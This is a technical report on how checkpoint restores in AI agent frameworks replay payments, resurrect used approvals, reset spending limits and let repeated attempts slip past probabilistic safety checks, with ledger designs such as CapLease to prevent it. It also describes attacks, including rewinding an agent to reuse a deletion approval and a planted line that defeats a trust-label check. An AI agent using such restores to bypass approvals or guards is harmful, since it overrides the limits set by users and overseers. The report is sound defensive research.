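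*Stopping duplicate Stripe charges in n8n (webhook retries)*, a post on the forum of the automation tool n8n, describes a workflow that charges a customer whenever a webhook arrives from Stripe. If Stripe gets no timely answer, it resends the webhook, and the workflow charges the customer again. The harm is the same as in Bob's case, but the cause is a repeated incoming message. *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, by a user of the code editor Cursor, reports that undoing one agent's changes also undid those of every other active agent. That restore reverted too much, but it did not involve a repeated action or an already used approval.

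The survey also relies on what it calls an industry study, Schneider's *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (2026), which is a blog post published by Diagrid. Schneider argues that LangGraph, Google's ADK and CrewAI (a framework in which agents with different roles divide up tasks) all offer checkpoints but fall short for production use. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the conclusion because Diagrid sells a competing product.

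When a LangGraph node pauses to ask a person a question, it restarts from the beginning after the person answers. LangChain warns in the documentation that "any code before the interrupt runs again". Suppose one node asks the user to approve a $500 payment to Bob, makes the payment, then shows the receipt and asks the user to confirm it. When the user confirms, LangGraph runs the node again from the top. It has a recorded answer to the first question, so it doesn't ask again. The code receives the old "yes" and pays Bob a second time. The run has repeated an action (action replay) and reused an approval that was already spent (authority resurrection), without a crash or a deliberate rollback.

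Developers can't easily detect this restart in code. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, the restart is intentional, and code in a node has no supported way to check whether it is resuming after a person's answer. LangGraph has an internal flag for this, but it also sets the flag when it retries a node after an error. Putting the payment in its own node prevents it from repeating when the run resumes after an answer, but not after a crash.

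### Five ways a restore can break a run

A forgotten payment is only one kind of mismatch that a restore can cause. Wu and colleagues define a more general requirement, which they call execution continuity. The security-relevant states, decisions and effects that survive a restore must fit together in some valid history of a run without a rollback. A restore can break this requirement by producing a state that could never have occurred in such a run, or a possible state from which the next step is no longer valid. Bob's case is of the second kind. "Approved and not yet paid" is an ordinary state for the agent, but the approval can't justify repeating a payment that has already happened.

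Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes, each of which can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the restore follows the product's documentation.

**Missing internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out a component inside the system that the rest of the run needs. Let N be the set of components the run needs and K, as before, the set the checkpoint covers. When N ⊈ K, the failure occurs if a component in N but outside K comes back in a different state from the one it had at the checkpoint.

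For example, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that describes what to install on a server, and the framework records that the manifest is valid. The manifest is in a temporary workspace that the checkpoint doesn't cover. After a crash, the framework restores the record, but other software rebuilds the workspace from its original template. The agent then relies on the record and deploys the rebuilt manifest, which it never checked.

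In that example the missing component is too old, but it can also be too new, as when edits made by shell commands survive a rewind in Claude Code. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a Cursor user reports that a restore reverted the main agent's changes but left those of its subagents, which the user had to undo by hand. File size can also matter, since Hermes leaves files larger than 10 MB out of its checkpoints.

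A restore can produce an **inconsistent internal state**, in which all the restored components are present but come from different moments. Wu and colleagues define a consistent checkpoint as one that, if it reflects an event, also reflects every earlier event in the covered components that led to it.

Suppose an agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it, and notes in the conversation that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the repair. Both are genuine, but the agent may assume the note refers to the vulnerable file and submit it without testing again. Cline lets a user create this combination deliberately by restoring only the files. A mismatch can also happen by accident. In *Undoing an agent's changes deletes the chat history*, a Cursor user reports that after they chose to discard an agent's changes, the conversation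 was gone but the changes were still in the project.

A restore returns the agent to its saved state, but the outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. A restored decision goes wrong if it rests on an assumption that was true at the checkpoint and has since become false.

An agent's checkpoint might include a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company after the checkpoint, a restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to a former employee. A restore can also put a supplier back on the approved list after the company has removed them.

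Vague wording makes this failure more likely. In the runs they studied, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on something outside the saved state. The most common were "now" (222 instances) and "current state" (178). An approval to "pay the current balance" covers a different amount when the balance changes, whereas an approval to pay $500 stays fixed. The researchers therefore recommend storing specific times, versions and identities.

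**Divergent re-execution** occurs when the agent acts differently the second time, even though the restored state and outside conditions are the same. This is harmless in itself, but becomes a security failure when the system applies a decision about the first attempt to the second. For example, an approval for one plan might remain valid after the agent switches to another.

Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a random sample of a project's tests before releasing a new version. The first sample includes a test that detects a defect, but the run crashes before saving the result. After the restore, the agent draws a new sample that doesn't include that test, all the tests pass, and the agent releases the defective version.

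Repeated restores make this worse by turning one chance into many. If an unwanted result has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a guard lets through 1% of forbidden requests, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for limiting repeated rollbacks in the systems they reviewed.

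Runs also diverged more when the restored state left the next step open. The state might not specify whether to inspect or modify a file first, what counts as a correct result, or which software is installed. Each gap leaves several reasonable ways to continue, and a small difference in sampling can change which one the agent takes.

An **unrecorded external effect** occurs when the agent changes something outside the recovery boundary and the restore removes the agent's record of the change. If the agent repeats the change, the result is action replay, as with Bob's second payment. The service accepted that payment because it had a new reference. The new reference is a case of divergent re-execution, so action replay and divergent re-execution can occur together.

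The agent can also lose track of an effect that still matters. Suppose it asks a cloud service for a new access key. The service creates the key, but the agent crashes before recording its identifier. After the restore, the agent requests another key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but the agent's state contains no record that would prompt anyone to revoke it.

Attackers can exploit such failures as well, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated with end-to-end attacks on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph.

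### How often the failures occurred

Wu and colleagues measured all five on existing benchmark tasks. They used 241 tasks from TerminalBench, where agents do software engineering, system configuration and similar work at a command line, and 106 from three parts of AgentBench, which involve a Linux shell, SQL databases and a simulated household. Five systems attempted each of the 347 tasks, for 1,735 executions. The underlying model was DeepSeek-v4.

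The researchers let each execution finish, then used the system's own mechanism to restore one of its checkpoints, chosen at random. They compared the restored state with the original and, where necessary, reran the later steps. To check for divergence, they ran those steps three times with the same restored state and relevant outside conditions. The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred, calculated from the researchers' counts.

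| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | Changed outside world | Divergent re-execution | Unrecorded external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
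| **All executions** | **67.2%** | **28.2%** | **11.4%** | **67.7%** | **2.3%** |

The differences largely follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's records together, so the records are consistent, but these systems don't save the files. Hermes and Cline save files and have to match them with a conversation, and this matching often fails. E2B saves the files and memory of the whole sandbox at the same moment, so the researchers found no missing or inconsistent internal state there.

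Wu and colleagues caution against reading the table as a security ranking, because the systems make checkpoints at different times. For E2B, the researchers themselves chose to take a snapshot after every tool call. E2B's zeros in the table also wouldn't carry over to a set-up that keeps the conversation on another server.

CrewAI's result of zero for a changed outside world also depends on when it makes checkpoints. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to CrewAI checkpointing at the start of a task, before the agent relies on anything external. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it checkpoints when a task ends. Both descriptions could be right if each task starts when the previous one ends, but a different workflow might well produce a different number.

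### What the rates mean

The 67.7% covers more than security problems, because the study's definition of "security-relevant" includes any state or output that, if changed, could "cause task failure or alter the task outcome". For example, if an agent looking for a mug in the simulated household searches a different cupboard after the restore and fails to find it, that could count as a security-relevant divergence, although nobody's permissions are involved. The rates for missing and inconsistent state use the same definition. These rates indicate that restores often change something that matters to the task, but they don't measure how often an agent exceeds its authority.

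The three repetitions also raise the figure for divergence, because the description suggests that one different result in three was enough to count. If so, and if the repetitions were independent, a single restore would have diverged in between 31% and 67.7% of cases, depending on how much the tasks differ from one another. The lower bound is 31% because 1 − (1 − 0.31)³ is about 0.67.

Detection errors make less difference. Wu and colleagues used AI agents to find the failures, then inspected every case by hand. Their reported error rates imply that missing internal state occurred in about 65% of executions, not 67.2%, and unrecorded external effects in about 2.6%, not 2.3%. But the inspectors were looking for the same five failures, so their agreement with the agents doesn't narrow the definition.

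Choosing one checkpoint at random probably makes some failures look rarer than they would be in practice, because the checkpoint may come after the only step that could cause trouble. Users, however, usually go back because of something the agent did, and they choose a point before it happened. An attacker who can influence when a restore happens has even more reason to pick a bad moment.

The 2.3% rate for unrecorded external effects is the least informative of the five rates for payment and email agents. Wu and colleagues say it is low mainly because most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, system settings, databases or a simulated home, rather than external actions. The published table divides the failures by all 1,735 executions. To estimate the risk for an agent that pays bills, one would divide them by only the executions in which the agent changed something external after the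 checkpoint. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately caused failures around the external action in 96 workflows, and recovery went wrong more than 90% of the time.

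## Deciding which state a restore may turn back

If the framework had updated its count of the approval's uses before paying, and kept that count in storage that a restore doesn't touch, the policy check would have blocked Bob's second $500 payment. But a restore has to turn back some state to be useful, so anyone building the enforcement has to decide, item by item, which permission state it may turn back.

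### Listing what the policy check reads

Starting from the policy check works best, because the checkpoint's contents alone don't show which items affect permissions. For each tool call with a lasting effect, the developer lists every value that could change the check's result. For `send_payment`, these include the current rules, the approval and its remaining uses, the running total against any spending limit, and the label that records where the account number came from. If a second model judges risky calls, its earlier verdicts belong on the list too.

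Some inputs are easy to miss because people don't usually think of them as permissions. For example, a company might keep its list of approved suppliers as a file in the agent's workspace.

The developer then asks, for every item, whether restoring an older value could make the policy check allow a call that it would deny with the latest value. If so, the item should be forward-only, meaning that a restore leaves its latest value in place. A forward-only value can still move in either direction. For example, a refund can lower a spending total and an administrator can loosen a policy, but each change must be recorded as a new event.

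Shah and Kathrotia divide state similarly, based on what the agent can tamper with. The agent can change its workspace and long-term memory, and a rollback cuts off the session history, so they put active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The table applies the question to eight common items.

| Item | What a restore should do | Reason | Where to keep it |
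|---|---|---|---|
| Used approvals | Leave as they are | The payment or deletion they covered has already happened | Authorization ledger |
| Spending counters | Leave as they are | Restoring the agent doesn't return the money | Authorization ledger |
| Revocations | Leave as they are | The checkpoint may be older than the revocation | The same ledger as the approvals |
| Policy version | Leave as it is | An old policy may allow calls that the new one forbids | A policy store that only administrators can change |
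| Narrowed permissions | Leave as they are, unless an approver agrees to widen them | The earlier policy allows more | A policy server outside the agent's process |
| Recorded denials | Leave as they are, unless a person overrules them | Every new attempt gives a fallible check another chance to fail | A decision log next to the ledger |
| Validation results | Turn back passes with the version they describe; keep failures | A pass applies to one version only | The framework's records, with a fingerprint of the version; failures in the decision log |
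| Trust labels | Turn back with the content they describe; keep later warnings | Content without its label may look trustworthy | With the content, written by the framework; warnings in the ledger |

### Approvals, spending and revocations

Used approvals are the clearest case of state that a restore should not turn back. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the double-payment experiment with Claude Code, requires that consumed credentials stay consumed after a restore. In its example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and carries out the deletion. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the service keeps no list of used tokens, the second deletion goes through, and the manager's records show approval for only the first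 customer.

Spending counters fail in the same way, but the loss can grow with every restore. Suppose an agent has a limit of $1,000, and the framework keeps the running total in restorable state. (The figures are the report's own arithmetic, not measurements.) The agent starts from a checkpoint with a total of zero and spends $700. A restore sets the total back to zero, and the agent can spend another $1,000, or $1,700 in all. If it uses up the whole limit before each restore, then after k restores it can have spent

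(k + 1) × $1,000.

More generally, if the limit is L and the checkpoint records c as already spent, k restores raise the ceiling to L + k(L − c). A later checkpoint therefore allows less overspending. With a $1,000 limit, three restores raise the ceiling to $2,200 if $600 was already spent at the checkpoint, and to $4,000 if nothing was. If the counter is kept in the ledger, the ceiling stays at $1,000 however many times the user restores.

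Revocations need to be in the same ledger as the approvals. If they are in separate databases, the payment software may read "approved" from one just before the revocation reaches the other. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a single ledger puts revocations and actions in order. If the revocation comes first, the action can't start. If the action has already started, recovery continues it rather than starting a new one. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between revocations and actions across two versions of the design and found no case in which a revoked approval still took effect. A payment can still go through, however, if the user revokes approval after it has started.

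### Policies and narrowed permissions

A restore should leave the policy version at its latest value even when it rolls back the rest of the agent's configuration. If an administrator forbids payments abroad on Tuesday, restoring Monday's checkpoint shouldn't allow them again. Xu and colleagues attach a policy version number to each approval, and their software rejects a call if that number doesn't match the current version, so an approval from Monday can't be used on Wednesday to make a payment that Tuesday's policy forbids.

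Permissions that the system narrowed during a run are harder to classify, because people sometimes restore a run to undo a narrowing. Suppose the agent read Bob's invoice first, and Progent narrowed the payment rule to allow only Bob's account. The user then realises that Carol's bill was the urgent one and restores the run to the point before the agent chose an invoice. The agent can't pay Carol unless the restore also undoes the narrowing. But a restore that does this might also undo a narrowing that the system made because an email looked suspicious, and the software can't easily tell the two apart.

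Progent's test offers a solution, although Shi and colleagues don't apply it to restores. By that test, returning to the wider earlier policy is an expansion and needs the approver's agreement. The framework can show the user which permissions the restore would bring back and ask about only those. The user then has to answer a question before the restore, but only when the old policy is wider than the current one.

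### Denials and validation results

Although a denial leaves nothing behind in the outside world, storing it matters a great deal when the check is probabilistic, like the second model in SafeHarness, because the check may allow the same call next time. Storing it hardly matters for a fixed rule, which will deny the same call again.

Suppose such a check wrongly passes a certain bad call 2% of the time, and repeated restores let the agent make the call 50 times. The formula for repeated attempts, which assumes independent verdicts, gives the probability of at least one pass as

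1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the system keeps the first denial and applies it to every later attempt, the probability stays at 2%, again by this report's own arithmetic. Keeping the denial also means nobody has to estimate how the probability grows with repeated attempts. That would be hard to do, since a real model's verdicts on the same call probably aren't independent: whatever led to one verdict may lead to the same verdict again. Without a kept denial, the true figure for 50 attempts would therefore lie somewhere between 2% and 64%.

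A stored denial only helps if the system recognises the call when the agent repeats it. The system should compare the recipient, amount and currency, and ignore the note and transaction reference, which the model rewrites on every run. An attacker can still request $499 instead of $500 and get a new decision, so it makes sense to also count denials across the whole task and stop the run after a few. Storing denials makes mistaken ones permanent, so a person needs a way to overrule them. The system should store a person's refusals too, because otherwise a restore to just before the question lets the agent ask again, and a tired user may eventually approve the call.

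Passing and failing validation results need different handling. The framework can store a fingerprint of the tested version with a passing result and compare it with the file before any step that depends on the test, so that the pass isn't applied to the wrong version. A failure should stay on record for as long as anyone might release that version. In Wu and colleagues' example of the agent that tests a random sample before a release, a saved failure would have kept the decision from resting on the second, luckier sample alone. The framework has to log the failure as soon as the test fails, since in the example the crash came before the agent saved anything.

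### Trust labels on content

A restore that brings back an old web page or email should also bring back its trust label, and any content the restore leaves in place should keep its label. Suppose Claude Code used a shell command to save text from a stranger's website, and the only record of where the text came from was in the conversation. Rewinding the conversation would erase that record but leave the saved text in place.

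The framework has to write the label itself, based on which tool call returned the content. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a simple origin check relied on the source stated in the tool's output, so a single planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed this flaw.

If someone learns after the checkpoint that a source is malicious, a restore must not undo that warning. Restored content from that source should carry the new, lower label, not the old one saved in the checkpoint.

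Discarded content can also keep influencing the model through the server that runs it. To save time, the server may store intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV (key-value) cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which leftover cache from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session open across the restore, and much less in caches looked up by the request's exact text. Until the framework has rebuilt the cache or confirmed that no cache from the abandoned branch survived, it should treat the restored session as still exposed to whatever that branch had read.

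### What a restored run may do

Together, these decisions give a rule for the permissions of a restored run. Let C be the set of tool calls that the permissions in the checkpoint allow, and N the set that the current policy allows. Let X be the set of calls that depend on an approval that the agent has already used up or someone has revoked. The restored run may make the calls in

(C ∩ N) \ X,

that is, the calls that both the checkpoint and the current policy allow, minus those whose approval is gone.

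Suppose that at the checkpoint the agent may read invoices, pay Bob $500 under an unused approval, and pay Carol up to $300 under a standing rule. After the checkpoint, the agent pays Bob, and the company drops Carol as a supplier. The agent also reads an email that asks for a summary on Slack, and the approver lets it post there. Then the user restores the run. Carol is no longer in N, Slack was never in C, and Bob's approval is in X, so the agent can only read invoices.

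The rule is an inference from requirements that different works state separately. Zheng and colleagues require used credentials to stay used. In Xu and colleagues' design, changing the session or policy version can't create a second authorization from the same confirmation. The software has to update or narrow the existing record, or the user has to confirm again. Neither requirement limits the run to what the checkpoint allowed. That part of the rule rests on least privilege alone. An agent that hasn't yet read the email about Slack has no need to post there. Dropping the permission is also safer, since the user may have restored the run because the email was malicious.

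The same reasoning applies to an unused approval that the user gave after the checkpoint. The restored run asks for approval again, and the user grants it again. Unless the ledger cancels the earlier approval, the agent now has two approvals for a payment the user wanted to make once.

The main drawback of the rule is that a restored task may be unable to finish. The checkpoint holds a plan that made sense under the old policy, and the agent may be halfway through it. If the agent has already booked a delivery from Carol and the new policy forbids paying her, a person has to step in. Restoring the old policy along with the plan would avoid this, but anyone who could trigger a restore could then escape a new restriction.

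A good explanation of a refusal helps the agent recover from it. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks that included an attack. Structured feedback about each refusal raised the number of tasks completed safely from 9 to 37, and asking the agents to replan around the reason for the refusal raised it to 55. These tasks involved attacks, not restores, and 45 of them still failed even with replanning. The framework can also work out the rule before the restore and warn the user that, for example, the payment to Carol will no longer go through. The user might then choose a different checkpoint or ask for a new approval first.

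### When the ledger itself goes back

All of this assumes that the ledger is never rolled back. Xu and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantees and class a ledger rollback as a failure of the trusted part of the system. It can happen without an attacker. A developer might put the ledger's database inside the sandbox, where restoring a snapshot would also revert the ledger, or an administrator might restore it from last night's backup after a disk failure. Every approval used since the backup then looks unused again, for every agent at once.

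This can happen in practice with Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing other software's passwords, keys and access tokens. According to HashiCorp, restoring a snapshot overwrites the state of the whole Vault cluster with the snapshot's data. In 2024 a user reported in GitHub issue 28378 that a single-use token had reappeared after such a restore and that nobody could revoke it. The token had authorized the snapshot, which suggests that Vault copied its database while the token was still in use and so still in the database. Zheng and colleagues cite the issue as evidence that the pattern occurs in production infrastructure. The issue is one user's report and involves no AI agent, but it concerns software built mainly to manage credentials.

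Vault can also restore selectively. HashiCorp's *recover a secret* explains that an administrator can load a snapshot alongside the live system and copy back individual secrets, such as one deleted by mistake, while the rest of the cluster keeps its present state. This works only for some kinds of secret, and Vault unloads the snapshot after 72 hours. For a ledger, the same approach would mean recovering damaged entries one at a time and never replacing the list of used approvals with an older one.

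### Recognising an old copy

As with webhooks and tokens, a valid signature doesn't show that a copy of the ledger is the latest one. The ledger also needs a property called state continuity. *Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, describes this property for small protected programs that must survive crashes and power cuts. Such a program must either continue from its last stored state or stop when it detects tampering, and an attacker must not be able to pass off an old state as the latest.

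The obvious tool for detecting an old copy of the ledger is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. Whenever the ledger changes, it raises the counter, say from 41 to 42, and saves the new number with its new state. When it restarts, it compares the saved number with the counter. An old copy contains 41, but the counter is at 42, so the ledger rejects the copy.

If the machine crashes after the counter reaches 42 but before the new state reaches the disk, the newest copy of the state is still numbered 41 and the ledger can never start again, as Parno, Lorch and colleagues pointed out in *Memoir* (2011). Letting the software repeat its last request after a crash would solve this, but an attacker could then fake a crash and submit a different request, which amounts to a rollback.

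Memoir replaces the counter with a summary of everything the program has ever received. If rₙ is the n-th request and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the summary is

hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ), with h₀ = 0.

A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. Before each request, ordinary software saves the request and the previous state to disk. The protected program then updates the summary in protected memory before carrying out the request. After a crash, the software returns the previous state and the last request. The program hashes them together and runs the request again if the result matches the protected summary. Any other request gives a different hash, so the program can repeat only the request that was already under way.

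The program has to update the summary before an attacker can learn the result of a request. Parno and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses a password, notices from the delay that the guess was wrong, and cuts the power. If the program hadn't already updated the summary, there would be no record of the wrong guess, and the attacker could keep guessing without limit.

Memoir works only for deterministic programs, which always give the same result for the same state and request. A ledger can easily meet this condition because recording one use of an approval involves no randomness, but the agent may produce a different call when it runs again. So Memoir's method can protect the record of Bob's payment, but it can't make the agent safe to re-execute.

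At the time, the standard security chip was required to support only one counter increment every five seconds, and its protected memory wore out after about 100,000 writes, which would take less than 28 hours at one write per second. Parno and colleagues therefore built a second version that writes to this memory only twice each time the machine starts but needs a backup power supply. Their protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, which hardly matters for a payment that waits for a person's approval.

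ROTE (Matetic et al., 2017) spreads the record over several machines. According to *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs*, ROTE stores monotonic counters and has the same core as two later systems, Narrator and TIKS, which store the state itself. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.) That core is a form of echo broadcast, in which a machine sends a value to the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. Restoring an old copy of one machine is therefore not enough to roll back the record, but a company that restores all the machines from the same night's backup could still lose the record.

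### Letting the service check for old state

The service that carries out an action can also detect a restored client. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024) designed a system for permissions that depend on history, though their concern was stolen access tokens, not restored agents. One of their examples is a trip planner that searches a user's email for bookings and needs to read each message only once. Someone who steals its token shouldn't be able to reread messages the planner has already read.

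In this system, the client app stores the history of its own requests and sends the relevant part with each new one. For each object, such as an email, the service stores only a short integrity tag computed from the latest history. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the tag from the history the client sent and denies the request if the result doesn't match the stored tag. Otherwise it runs the developer's policy, for instance "at most one read", and carries out the request. It then updates its tag and sends the new history back to the client. Cao and colleagues left the history with the client because it could grow without limit and people could otherwise use the service as free storage. For requests involving one object, the checks added 4.3% to the response time.

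If a restore gives an agent an old copy of its history, the copy no longer matches the service's tag, and the service denies the request. This works even if the agent doesn't remember what it did, but it also locks out an honest agent until it obtains the current history. For a payment approval, the history is a single small number that the service can store itself, so there is little reason to leave it with the client. The design also needs the service's cooperation, and the service's tags could revert if its operator restores a backup.

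At least one component must never be restored, but it can be very small. An administrator who has to restore the ledger from a backup could increase a separate recovery number, kept in protected hardware or on paper, and have the policy check refuse every approval that carries an older number. People would then compare the ledger with the bank's records and confirm the approvals that are still unused. Even a counter limited to one increment every five seconds is fast enough to hold the recovery number.

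## Limiting how often one approval can be used

Even if no restore can change the authorization ledger, counting tokens in it doesn't limit how often one approval can be used. Suppose the user approves a payment to Bob. The issuer, which is the trusted code that turns approvals into permissions, creates a single-use token, and the payment software crosses it off a list when the agent uses it. Each token works only once, but the list doesn't prevent the issuer from creating another token for the same approval.

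Suppose the issuer creates token z₁, the agent uses it to pay Bob $500, and the service's reply is lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it plans the step again and requests permission to pay Bob $500. The user approved that payment, so the issuer creates z₂. The payment software has no record of z₂, so it accepts the token. Bob receives $1,000 in total, even though each token was used only once. A restore can lead to the same result, because the restored agent has no record of z₁.

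Xu and colleagues use the term "semantic replay" for cases where a system issues, admits or carries out an action more times than its approval allows, even though every token works only once. They describe seven ways in which a system can overuse or misuse an approval. A list of used tokens prevents only the reuse of an old token. It doesn't stop the issuer from creating a fresh token, two workers from passing the same check at the same moment, or the software from turning a single "yes" from the user into two approvals.

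### Counting the approval instead of the token

CapLease, Xu and colleagues' system, counts uses of the approval itself. It runs after another component, such as a policy check, has accepted a call. It must then be able to recognise the approval when the agent returns with a new session, token or wording.

The first part of the answer is the action identity:

σ = (P, h_c, h_a, R)

P is the user the agent acts for, h_c is a fingerprint of the operation, h_a is a fingerprint of its complete arguments, and R is the target resource. For Bob's bill, the operation is `send_payment`, the arguments are 500 US dollars to "acct_bob", and the resource is Bob's account. CapLease records the agent, session and task separately from the identity, to restrict who may use the approval and where. Changing them doesn't create a new approval, so an agent that restarts under a new session number can't make an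 extra payment.

The identity isn't enough by itself, because Bob may send another $500 bill next month. If the ledger counted only σ, it would block that payment as a repeat. CapLease therefore also records the confirmation event e, which is the user's authenticated "yes" to a question that displayed the action and the budget. An approval is then the triple

α = (σ, e, b),

where b is the budget. Next month's bill has the same σ but a new e, so it gets its own budget.

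The ledger allows only one record for each pair (σ, e). When the agent asks again under the same confirmation, the issuer returns the existing record with its remaining uses. Xu and colleagues' prototype enforces this with a unique index in an SQL database, so two simultaneous requests can't both create a record.

The executor, the software that carries out calls, receives a signed copy of the record, which Xu and colleagues call a manifest. Changing the amount or the budget in the copy invalidates the signature. The manifest does not authorize a call by itself, because the executor still has to claim a use in the ledger. Restoring a checkpoint that contains an old manifest therefore does not bring back a used approval.

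### Issued, prepared, committed

Each permitted use of an approval is a slot in the ledger, and a slot normally moves through three states. It begins as issued. Before sending the payment, the executor checks the manifest, its expiry date, the agent's identity, the action and the policy version, and then changes the slot to prepared. It does this with a compare-and-swap, an operation that writes a new value only if the old value is still the expected one. In SQL, this can be one conditional update:

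```
UPDATE slots SET state = 'prepared'
WHERE record = 'r-41' AND slot = 1 AND state = 'issued'
```

If two workers run this at once, the database changes the row for only one of them. The other gets a count of zero changed rows and must not send a payment.

Preparing the slot also fixes an idempotency key,

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool),

where H is a hash, ν is the record's number and j is the slot's number. The executor sends k with the payment. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger checks the receipt and marks the slot committed.

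The middle state is necessary because the ledger and the bank generally can't update their records in a single transaction. If the ledger marked the slot as used only after the payment, a crash between the payment and the update would leave the slot looking unused. If it marked the slot as used before the payment and recorded nothing else, a crash would leave the approval used and no way to tell whether Bob had been paid. "Prepared" means that an attempt has begun and that any further attempt must use the same key.

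A user can revoke a slot only while it is in the issued state. An agent can delegate the payment to a helper agent, in which case CapLease creates a narrower copy of the permission under the same approval. The copy may have an earlier expiry or a smaller budget, but it keeps the same action and confirmation. Creating it uses up or reserves part of the original permission's budget. If that budget is one payment, the agent can pay Bob or delegate the payment, but not both.

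### Bob's payment, with a crash in the middle

With CapLease and a service that honours idempotency keys, the crash that led to Bob's second payment, "pay-c21e", goes like this:

| Event | Slot 1 of record r-41 | Total paid to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves one payment of $500 | Issued | $0 |
| The executor claims the slot and computes k | Prepared | $0 |
| The service pays Bob, and the process crashes before the receipt arrives | Prepared | $500 |
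| The restored agent asks again, as "pay-c21e", and the issuer returns r-41 | Prepared | $500 |
| The executor resends the payment with k, and the service returns its earlier result | Committed | $500 |

The key comes from the ledger, not from the model's own references, so it stays the same however the model rewrites the call.

If the crash instead happened before the payment left the machine, the slot is still in the prepared state, and the executor again sends the payment with k. The service has not received k before, so it pays Bob. The executor doesn't have to find out which of the two crashes occurred.

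If the service ignores idempotency keys, resending the payment after the first crash gives Bob $1,000. The ledger can still show that an attempt is unfinished, and the operator can have a person check Bob's account before anyone resends the payment.

The key includes the slot number because one approval can cover identical actions. Suppose the user approves two $500 payments to Bob, for May and June, giving the approval a budget of two. If the key depended only on the action and the confirmation, the service would treat the June payment as a repeat of the May payment and never send it. Assigning the payments to slots 1 and 2 gives them different keys.

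A restore can still lead to an early payment. The agent makes the May payment, which commits slot 1, and the user then restores a checkpoint from before that payment. The agent's restored state shows no payments, so it asks to pay Bob for May again. Slot 2 is free, so the ledger admits the call, and Bob gets June's money in May. The ledger refuses any third payment, so the total never exceeds the $1,000 that the user approved. But the budget limits only the number of payments, and the ledger cannot distinguish a May payment from a June one. Two separate approvals, each naming an invoice as its resource, would avoid the problem.

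### What the guarantee depends on

Xu and colleagues state their guarantee as a chain of inequalities. For one approval over a whole run,

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ b.

Issues are the slots the ledger makes available, admissions are the slots an executor prepares, and effects are the payments that happen. The single record and its slot counter keep issues within the budget. Each slot can go from issued to prepared only once, so admissions can't exceed issues. Every retry of a prepared slot uses the same key, so a service that honours keys carries out at most one payment per admission.

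Each step needs something to hold outside the proof:

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The issuer gives equivalent calls the same identity, and different calls different ones | One approval covers the wrong action, or the software treats a repeat as new |
| The descriptions of tools and the records of where data came from are correct | The policy check accepts a harmful action, and CapLease faithfully limits it to b uses |
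| Repeats of one question to the user keep the same confirmation number | One "yes" creates two budgets |
| The ledger is durable, handles updates in a single order, and never goes back | Used slots look unused, or two executors claim the same slot |
| Nobody can forge the identity of a user or agent, or a manifest | Another agent uses the approval, or someone changes what it covers |
| The service honours the idempotency key | Issues and admissions stay within b, but effects may not |

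The agent must also have no other way to reach the payment service. If it holds the company's bank password, it can pay Bob without going through the ledger.

Xu and colleagues tested the second assumption by deliberately violating it. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 test cases led to an unsafe action. That rose to 97% of cases when they labelled tools with side effects as read-only, and 94% when they labelled outside text as coming from the user. Signing a tool's description prevents tampering, but not mistakes by the person who wrote it.

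### Deciding when two calls are the same action

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A restored agent may write the amount as 500 the first time and "500.00" the second, or leave out the currency because the tool defaults to dollars, so comparing the text of the two calls would fail to match them. Before comparing calls, the issuer has to put each one into a canonical form that is the same for all calls with the same effect. Standardizing the order of fields and the format of numbers is easier, but someone also has to know, for every tool, what the defaults are, which fields change the effect, and whether "Bob" and "acct_bob" are the same account.

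The issuer can mistakenly give two equivalent calls different identities, which is an evasion, or give calls with different effects the same identity, which is a collision. Collisions are more dangerous, because an approval to pay Bob might then cover a payment to somebody else. The harm from an evasion depends on the rest of the design. CapLease ties each confirmation to one identity, so the issuer should refuse a call whose identity doesn't match. But the software may then ask the user again, and if the user agrees, the second payment to Bob gets a new confirmation and budget.

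Xu and colleagues tested their rules on 648 pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools, half of them equivalent and half with different effects. Tool-specific rules cut evasion from 13.9% of the equivalent pairs (45) to 0.9% (3). None of the 324 pairs with different effects collided, but that result is still compatible with a collision rate of nearly 1%, and an attacker would look for the rare pair that collides. CapLease rejects calls that it can't classify, which is safer than guessing, but someone has to handle the rejections.

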